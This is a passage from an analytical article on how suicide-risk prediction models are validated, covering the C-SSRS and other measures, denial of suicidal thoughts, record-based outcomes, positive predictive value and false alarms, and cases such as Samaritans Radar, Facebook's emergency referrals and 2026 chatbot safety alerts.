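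Agreement was worse on the finer categories. Trained judges who rated videos of the interviews had kappas from 0.48 to 1.00 on these categories, and the number of patients in a given category often differed significantly between the C-SSRS and the newer version of the rival scale. A label for any suicidal ideation therefore has better support than one that separates suicidal thoughts with a method from those with intent.

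Giddens, Sheehan and Sheehan (2014) think the C-SSRS categories themselves are flawed. They count 32 possible combinations of passive ideation, active ideation, method, intent and plan, which the scale reduces to six. Someone who made a plan long ago and still means to carry it out, but has no current suicidal thoughts, fits none of the six. They also criticise the rule that the interviewer asks about method, intent and plan only if the patient reports "non-specific" suicidal thoughts. A patient whose thoughts are specific might answer no and never hear the other questions.

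One of the three critics owns the rival scale, so their verdict deserves somewhat less weight. But the problem with skipped questions is clear without relying on their judgment. In the Facebook study, people who denied both a wish to be dead and suicidal thoughts never saw the questions about a plan, and Ophir and colleagues would have counted anyone in that group who had a plan as not at risk.

### Questionnaires and single questions

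A self-report version of the C-SSRS costs less, but no interviewer is there to clear up misunderstandings. Researchers also use single questions from depression scales. The last question of the PHQ-9 covers both thoughts of being better off dead and thoughts of hurting oneself, so a person who self-injures without wanting to die can truthfully answer yes.

In *Comparison of Electronic Screening for Suicidal Risk* (2015), 1,416 patients at a psychiatric clinic answered the PHQ-9 suicide question and the C-SSRS on a computer. The PHQ-9 question flagged 24% of them and the C-SSRS flagged 6%, while clinicians recorded a suicide risk in their notes for 1.4%. With the notes as the reference standard, the C-SSRS identified 19 of the 20 cases and had 66 false positives, a positive predictive value of 22%. But some of those 66 patients may have told the computer something they did not tell the clinician,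 in which case they were wrongly counted as false positives.

The wording of a single question also causes both false positives and false negatives. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 1,570 people said whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves, then chose from a graded list of thoughts. Of the 1,238 who said yes, 109 (9%) chose nothing stronger than passive thoughts. Of the 332 who said no, 46 (14%) had thought that they should, or maybe should, kill themselves. If the list is right, the single question had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 72% for active suicidal thoughts. The SAIPH survey study also relied on a single question.

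The Suicide Probability Scale, which Cheng and colleagues used on Weibo, measures more than suicidal thoughts. Only eight of its 36 items concern suicidal ideation, and the others cover hopelessness, hostility and a low opinion of oneself. Each answer is scored from 1 to 4, so the total runs from 36 to 144. Someone who gave the lowest answer to all eight ideation items could still reach the cut-off of 80 by averaging about 2.6 on the other 28. A high score is therefore evidence of distress that often accompanies suicidal thoughts, but a researcher would need to look at the ideation items separately to learn whether someone has such thoughts. The cut-off also gives people with scores of 79 and 80 opposite labels, although they may have answered almost identically.

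Much of the evidence for these instruments comes from patients, while several of the social media studies recruited paid online workers. *Initial Validity and Reliability Data on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, a letter about an early validation study, says that C-SSRS results are only as good as the scale's validation in each population. Translations also need to be validated. According to *A Review of Suicide Risk Assessment Tools and Their Measured Psychometric Properties*, the Korean version had high internal consistency, but its validation study did not report whether people gave the same answers when retested.

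Careless answers are a particular problem online, where many of the Facebook study's recruits failed attention checks. False reports from careless respondents make up a larger share of recorded cases when the outcome is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 respondents have suicidal ideation and report it, and 40 of the other 950 answer a yes-or-no question at random. About 20 of those 40 will say yes, so 20 of the 70 recorded cases (29%) will be false. If 360 of the 1,000 had ideation and reported it, roughly the share in the Facebook sample, 20 false reports would make up only 5% of the recorded cases.

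### People who deny suicidal thoughts

At least in interviews, people denying suicidal ideation is a bigger problem than people answering carelessly. *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021) reviewed 22 studies and found that about half of people with suicidal ideation denied it when interviewed. About half of those who died by suicide, and about 30% of those who attempted it, had denied ideation in the week or month before.

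Some of these denials were probably true when people made them. Suicidal thoughts often last less than an hour, and a person who has none one day can be in danger a few days later. That explanation is weaker for one study in the review, in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal ideation on an app denied it by telephone less than 24 hours later. In *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021), Obegi told Psychiatric News that patients fear being shamed, accused of seeking attention or sent to hospital.

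Clinicians' records also miss suicidal ideation that patients report on questionnaires. In *Disagreement between self-reported and clinician-ascertained suicidal ideation*, 35.9% of 147 patients with bipolar disorder reported ideation on a questionnaire, but only 18.4% reported it to a clinician. *Agreement between self and psychiatrist reporting of suicidal ideation* found the same pattern at an emergency clinic for US veterans, where 199 of 377 patients reported ideation in a survey but psychiatrists noted it significantly less often.

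*Inconsistencies in Self-Reports of Suicidal Ideation and Attempts Across Assessment Methods* (Deming, Harris and colleagues, 2021) compared answers from 72 adults and 169 veterans in Boston who were asked about suicidal thoughts and attempts by telephone, in person, on a questionnaire, and in a confidential survey that they sealed in an envelope. Many people answered inconsistently, and the sealed survey produced the highest reported rates in both groups. The study found little sign of random answering or deliberate inaccuracy, although people who spend three or four hours in a laboratory are probably more careful than anonymous online workers. A confidential questionnaire seems a better choice than a telephone interview for a study that needs accurate labels more than it needs to respond to individual participants.

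A good model can look worse than it is when people deny suicidal thoughts in interviews. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have suicidal ideation, but 50 of them deny it. A model flags 80 of the 100, including 40 of the deniers, and 90 of the other 900 people. Its true PPV is 47% (80 of 170), but the interviews would confirm only 40 of the flags, for a PPV of 24%. Its measured sensitivity would still be correct, at 80%, because the model flags the same share of those who admit their thoughts as of those who deny them. Some of the apparent false alarms in the studies with assessed outcomes may therefore have been correct.

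### Hospital and death records

Hospital records do not depend on what people are willing to tell a researcher, but they exist only for people who received care. Someone who attempts suicide and recovers at home without telling a doctor is counted as not having made an attempt. People who did not attempt suicide can also be given a self-injury code. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies, including one by Walsh and colleagues with 5,167 patients. About 1,900 of those patients had a self-injury code in their records but had not attempted suicide. Some had injured themselves by accident, and others deliberately but without wanting to die.

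Records of suicidal thoughts are even less complete. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* examined the records of people in Sweden who had died by suicide. Staff in specialist care for physical conditions had noted suicidal thoughts or behaviour during the last two years of life in only 24% of cases. About a third had seen a doctor in such care in their final month, but most of them had no suicide risk assessment.

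Death records cover nearly everyone in countries with good registers, but someone still has to decide whether a death was suicide. *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues, 2022) followed 18,684 patients from a psychiatric emergency department in Stockholm and counted 107 suicides within a year. The register listed 26 of these (24%) as deaths of undetermined intent. The researchers included them to avoid undercounting, which is reasonable, although a few may have been accidents. If they had excluded these deaths, any correct predictions of them would have been counted as false alarms.

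A coroner may also be more likely to call a death suicide if the person had expressed suicidal ideation, as McHugh and colleagues point out. In *Community suicide rates and related factors within a surveillance platform*, reviewers in Kenya used past suicidal thoughts and attempts as part of the evidence when looking for suicides that interviews with relatives had missed. This may well find real suicides, but if researchers then test how well past suicidal thoughts predict suicide, some of the association will come from how the deaths were classified.

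### From suicidal thoughts to death

Even accurate answers about suicidal ideation predict death poorly. The table compares ideation and C-SSRS screening with machine-learning models that use health records and similar data.

| Study | Predictor of suicide | Follow-up | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| McHugh and colleagues | Expressed ideation | Varied | 0.68 | 41% | 86% |
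| Bjureberg and colleagues | C-SSRS screen, level 3 or above | One week | 0.72 | 57% | 76% |
| Bjureberg and colleagues | C-SSRS screen, level 3 or above | One year | 0.62 | 41% | 76% |
| Spittal and colleagues | Machine-learning models, cohort studies | Varied | 0.69 | 45% | 95% |

In Stockholm, the C-SSRS screen seemed to predict suicide better over a week than over a year, as one would expect if suicidal states change quickly. But only 13 people died by suicide in the first week, and the confidence interval for the one-week AUC runs from 0.58 to 0.86. Of the 3,776 patients who scored at least 3 (a score of 3 means suicidal thoughts that include a method), 37, or about 1%, died by suicide within a year.

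Some of the other 99% may be alive because of the care they received. The hospital admitted about half of these high scorers straight away, and if admission prevented a death, that patient's high score would count as a false alarm. More of the admitted patients died by suicide (24, compared with 13 of those not admitted), but these counts don't show whether admission prevented deaths, because doctors presumably admitted the people they were most worried about.

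*Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021), a larger American study, found an even lower sensitivity. It analysed C-SSRS screening of 92,643 emergency patients, 11 of whom died by suicide within a month, and the screener had identified two of those 11. Sensitivity was much higher, at 53%, for emergency visits for self-harm in the same period, so the evidence that the screener detects risk of later self-harm is stronger than the evidence that it detects risk of suicide death.

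Suicidal ideation is too common in psychiatric emergencies to distinguish well between patients at higher and lower risk of suicide. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found ideation in 76% of emergency presentations and only a very weak association with suicide. More specific questions, such as whether a patient has a suicide plan, may help. McHugh and colleagues found that suicide plans were associated with 8.5 times the odds of suicide, compared with 3.2 times for ideation of unspecified severity, although only four studies measured plans. Structured questions did no better than ordinary clinical judgement at identifying ideation that predicted suicide.

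Researchers have long known that individual risk factors are weak predictors. A 2017 meta-analysis by Franklin and colleagues found AUCs of only about 0.56 to 0.58, and Deming and colleagues cite it as evidence that prediction had not improved in decades of research. Many hoped that machine learning would do better by combining hundreds of factors from health records.

Spittal and colleagues found a pooled AUC of only 0.69 for suicide in cohort studies, nearly the same as McHugh and colleagues found for expressed ideation alone, though in different groups of people. At the cohort studies' average base rate of 0.7% a year, the PPV was 6%. Spittal and colleagues put the yearly suicide rate in the general population at 0.01%. At that rate, even if a model performed at the upper end of the pooled accuracy, only one in 1,000 of its flags would be correct.

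Models did better at predicting hospital-treated self-harm, but their performance depended heavily on how researchers chose participants. The pooled AUC was 0.80 in cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, and 0.93 in case-control studies, which select people with and without the outcome separately. Both types of study used the same outcome, so the difference is further evidence that the choice of participants can raise an AUC, as it may have done for some social media models.

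### Whether an imperfect interview is better than a post

Even if half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them to an interviewer, replacing content labels with interviews is still worthwhile, because researchers have at least partly measured the interviews' errors. They can ask the same person about suicidal thoughts in several ways, as Deming and colleagues did, and estimate how many cases each method misses. To find out how many suicidal people a content label misses, researchers have to assess people with clinical measures anyway. The estimates for interviews are still rough, and they leave out people who conceal their thoughts every time they are asked.

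Errors in clinical measures also have different causes from errors in post labels. The wording of Nora's post can mislead both an annotator and a model. But if she gives a wrong answer in an interview, she may do so because she fears being admitted to hospital, not because of how she worded her post. A model that reads the post is therefore less likely to reproduce that error and be scored as correct.

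This independence is incomplete, because someone who hides suicidal thoughts from an interviewer may also hide them online. Suppose 100 people have such thoughts. Fifty admit them in an interview, and 20 of those have posted about them. The other 50 deny them, and only 5 of those have posted. Posts would have a sensitivity of 40% (20 of 50) when compared with the interview, but their true sensitivity would be 25% (25 of 100). The 27% sensitivity in the Weibo survey could therefore be too high, which would make posts an even worse way to find people at risk.

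Assessments also cover people who post nothing relevant, such as the participants in the Hawaiian Instagram study who had suicidal ideation but no posts. Labels based on post content miss all of these people, so even an interview that identifies only half of them does better.

These advantages apply mainly to claims about someone's present state. Researchers making claims about later attempts need to follow people up, preferably using both hospital records and confidential questions, since each can find attempts that the other misses. The objection largely holds for claims about future deaths, because an interview about someone's current thoughts cannot confirm that they will die by suicide next year. Even a model that perfectly reproduced everyone's C-SSRS answers would predict suicide only as well as the C-SSRS does.

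Testing such a claim requires death records from a very large sample. At the US rate of 13.7 suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need to follow about 730,000 people for a year to observe 100 deaths. They would expect about one death every seven years among the 1,002 Facebook users.

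## What a positive prediction can justify

Most decisions about a flagged user do not require a prediction of death. A moderator needs far less evidence to open a post than a police officer needs to enter someone's home.

If a model learned from content labels, its flag means that a post resembles others that annotators marked as suicidal, which is a good reason for someone to read it. If researchers tested the model against questionnaires or interviews, they can estimate how likely a flagged person is to report suicidal ideation. That likelihood is often above average but below 50%, which is a reason to offer help or ask how the person is. Only a test against later suicide attempts can show that flagged people are more likely to attempt suicide.

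### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a model flags a forum post in which Nora describes her suicide attempt four years ago to encourage other people. A moderator spends a minute reading it. If the forum sends her a helpline number, she may find it clumsy, but it probably does her no harm. A clinical assessment takes an hour that someone on a waiting list could have used. If the forum calls the police, officers may turn up at her home, and she may never post on the forum again.

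On average, a response does more good than harm if:

PPV × benefit of a correct flag > (1 − PPV) × harm of a wrong flag

At a PPV of 10%, there are nine wrong flags for each correct one, so the average benefit of acting on a correct flag has to be more than nine times the average harm of acting on a wrong one. A helpline message could easily meet that threshold. An emergency call may not, even though saving a life would outweigh many unnecessary visits, because the benefit is averaged over all correct flags, and most people with suicidal thoughts would not have died without the visit.

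Moderators can also use flags just to decide which posts to read first. A false alarm then only delays the reading of another post, provided moderators still read the unflagged ones. Kaminsky and colleagues cite work by Burkhardt and colleagues suggesting that automated sorting of messages could cut response times by 15 minutes.

### False positives who later reported an attempt

Some false positives are still informative. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, analysed a survey of Norwegian adolescents aged 12 to 20. Of the 10,832 who answered a question in 1992 about whether they had ever tried to take their own life, 913 (8.4%) said yes. The researchers trained a model on 70% of the sample to identify these adolescents from a long questionnaire about depression, anxiety, loneliness, substance use, family and school.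 Its AUC on the other 30% was 0.89.

A false positive was someone the model flagged who had reported no attempt. Participants answered the survey's question about attempts again two years later. At a cut-off with 60% specificity, false positives were 3.0 times as likely to report a first attempt as people the model had correctly left unflagged, and at 97.5% specificity they were 7.2 times as likely.

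The model flags adolescents who resemble those who have attempted suicide, and problems such as depression often last, so some of those it flagged in 1992 may not have made an attempt yet. At stricter cut-offs, the false positives' average scores for depression, anxiety and suicidal ideation also came closer to those of the true positives.

The absolute risks are less striking. In 1994, 156 people reported a first attempt, about 2.3% of those who answered again and had reported no earlier attempt. If the rate was the same in the test group, about 4% of the false positives at the loosest cut-off and 14% at the strictest would have reported an attempt. The strictest cut-off left only about 75 false positives, and not all of them answered in 1994, so the sevenfold figure is probably based on fewer than ten attempts.

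The wording of the question may have inflated both ratios. The question covered any attempt ever made, so someone who hid an earlier attempt when asked in 1992 and admitted it in 1994 would count as a new case. The model would have been quite likely to flag that person, since it was built to identify people with past attempts.

Haghish and colleagues argue that researchers should give a model credit for such false positives instead of treating them all as errors. That makes sense when deciding whom to offer help, but it is a riskier way to score models, because a short depression questionnaire would probably produce informative false positives too. To compare the two fairly, researchers could check which finds more future attempts when both flag the same number of people.

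The result does not necessarily apply to models trained on content labels. Haghish and colleagues expect false positives to be at risk if the predictors have a lasting influence on suicidal behaviour, the model is highly accurate and the cut-off gives high specificity. When a content-label model wrongly flags a song lyric or a question about a friend, the person who posted it may share only some vocabulary with suicidal users. None of the main AUCs against assessed outcomes in the García-Martínez review reached the Norwegian model's 0.89.

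Some false alarms from content-label models surely involve people at risk. To find out how many, researchers could follow users whom annotators had labelled as not suicidal, both those the model flagged and those it did not, and later ask them about suicide attempts.

### Prompting chosen friends

Because false positives are unavoidable when an outcome is rare, Kaminsky and colleagues recommend using models such as SAIPH for responses that do little harm when a flag is wrong. They warn against using these models where each false alarm takes up scarce clinical resources.

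One proposed intervention uses a list of friends that the person at risk chooses in advance. When the person's score passes an individually set threshold, a program prompts a friend to get in touch, ideally before a crisis. The friend needs no mental health training, because the intervention might just be an invitation to talk or go hiking.

Prompting friends to spend time with someone suits what SAIPH seems able to measure, because its scores were associated with stress, and a stressed person who is not suicidal may still be glad of the company. But the prompts may not help even if they do no harm, and Kaminsky and colleagues present the idea as something to develop and evaluate. Friends might start ignoring the prompts after a while, or blame themselves if they ignored one before a suicide attempt.

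OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar service. An adult user nominates another adult, who must accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the situation. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message encouraging them to check in, with no details of the chat. Unlike the proposed use of SAIPH, this service depends on the user discussing self-harm.

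### Samaritans Radar

In 2014, the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free app that alerted people's followers without asking the people it monitored. The app searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "help me", according to BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. It then emailed the subscriber a link to any matching tweet and advice on offering support. Four days after the launch, 3,000 people had activated the app and it was tracking more than 1.64 million accounts, Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014) reports.

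Samaritans (2014) gave no accuracy figures in its launch announcement. It cited the correlation across US states that Jashinsky and colleagues had found, but that correlation is not evidence that an alert about a particular person would be right. Digiday (2014), citing the technology news site The Register, reports that only 4% of flagged tweets had been "validated as genuine", but does not explain who validated them. The emails asked subscribers whether the tweet worried them, so the figure may come from their answers, in which case it too measures how people read a post. If 4% of alerts were in fact correct, there were 24 wrong alerts for each correct one.

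An unnecessary email is a minor inconvenience to a subscriber, but critics were more concerned about the people being monitored. A petition warned that stalkers and bullies could use the app to find out when their targets were at a low point. A correct alert would then do more harm than a false one. Others feared that people would censor their own tweets and lose a place where they found support. Engadget added that too many mistaken emails could hide a real emergency.

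Samaritans replied that the app processed only public tweets and that the charity was not the "data controller", the body legally responsible for the data. Civil Society's *Samaritans takes legal advice over controversial Twitter monitoring app* quotes the charity as adding that, even if it were the controller, exemptions would probably apply because "vital interests" were at stake. The charity suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after launch. Samaritans says it later apologised, deleted the data and, in March 2015, closed the app permanently.

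The UK's data protection regulator rejected the legal defence in a December 2014 letter, which Information Rights and Wrongs' blog post *ICO* (2015) reproduces in full. The regulator concluded that Samaritans was a data controller and that the app had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law. It questioned whether a system with so few genuine alerts could be fair to the people it flagged. Samaritans had tested the app on many people, but most had some connection to the project. The regulator noted that it knew of no complaints indicating that anyone had suffered damage and distress.

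### Facebook's emergency referrals

In 2017, Facebook began using software to find suicidal posts. Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) explains that engineers trained the software on posts that friends and family had reported and on reviewers' decisions about those posts. These decisions are content labels, so a high score means a post resembles earlier ones that reviewers judged to express suicidal thoughts.

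Keyword lists had not been enough, partly because people use the same words to complain about homework, so the engineers added other inputs, such as the time of day and the comments below a post. Friends who take a post seriously may ask whether its author is all right or, in the most urgent cases, where the author is. Their comments can add information that the post lacks, because friends may know more about the author than a stranger does.

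A staff member reads each flagged post and decides whether to show support options to its author. According to Facebook (2018), staff may contact local authorities if the danger seems imminent.

Facebook has published several counts of these contacts. Its *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reports that automatic detection was followed by over 100 wellness checks (visits by emergency responders) in one month. In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), the company's head of safety cites 3,500 reports in a year, about ten a day, as a sign of how well the technology was working. But more false alarms would also have raised the count.

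Meta (2026), Facebook's parent company, says that it made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in 2025. This total is not comparable with the earlier ones because it does not separate posts found by software from those reported by users. About 1,900 of the referrals would have been unnecessary if 90% concerned someone in imminent danger, and about 9,500 if only half did.

Facebook also reported that staff escalated posts to local authorities twice as quickly when software had marked them as urgent. That is useful, but none of these publications gives the system's sensitivity or PPV, or describes what responders found and what happened to people afterwards. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page states that wellness checks have saved lives. Some probably have, but outsiders cannot estimate how many lives were saved or compare that benefit with any harm.

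The law review article *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019) lists possible harms, including unnecessary involuntary confinement, violent confrontations with police and an increased risk of suicide. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* describes a reported visit by Mumbai police to a young man's home, and notes that police there can authorise involuntary psychiatric intervention. It also says few details are available about how Facebook consulted experts and people who had survived suicide attempts.

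Facebook's main safeguard against such errors is human review. The company also says, in a notice added in 2021, that its algorithms identify content and are not intended to diagnose anyone. That description fits a model trained on content labels, so a high score alone cannot justify sending the police, but an explicit message about an imminent attempt can, whatever the model's PPV. A friend who read such a message would call for help, and a reviewer can reasonably do the same.

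### Platform systems in 2026

Meta still uses software to find and rank posts for staff to review. It left the European Union out of the 2017 expansion. Instagram's *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* later announced that staff in the UK could act on posts found by the software, while talks with the EU regulator continued. On its current page, Meta says only that it can use the technology to get help to people "in many countries".

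Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes a system that messages parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager tries several searches about suicide or self-harm in quick succession. The alerts became available worldwide in August. Searches for the word "suicide" count, so a pupil researching an essay could trigger an alert. Meta accepts some unnecessary alerts, but recognises that too many would make them less useful.

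In July, Meta added alerts about teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Staff review every flagged chat and alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Teenagers have not picked their parents as confidants for this purpose, unlike the friends in Kaminsky's proposal, and a mistaken alert could do harm if parent and teenager already get on badly. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about both adults' and teenagers' chats.

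Chatbot companies also flag users based on the content of their conversations, so the flags don't measure how many users are suicidal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that the estimate may change substantially and that useful detection requires tolerating some false positives. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier that flags both possible suicidal ideation and fictional scenarios about suicide. Flagged users see a banner pointing to sources of support, which a novelist can easily ignore.

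### Claims a paper may make

The outcome used to test a model limits what a paper can claim, however well the model scores. Each claim in the middle column also applies only to people like those the model was tested on.

| Outcome used in the test | Claim a good result can support | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content label | The model finds posts or users that readers would label as suicidal | These users have suicidal thoughts |
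| Current ideation, from a questionnaire or interview | Flagged people are more likely to report suicidal ideation | They are more likely to attempt suicide later |
| Past attempt, from a questionnaire or interview | Flagged people are more likely to report a past attempt | They are at risk now |
| Attempt after the prediction | Flagged people are more likely to attempt suicide during the follow-up period | They are more likely to die by suicide |
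| Suicide death after the prediction | Flagged people are more likely to die by suicide during the follow-up period | Acting on the flags prevents deaths |
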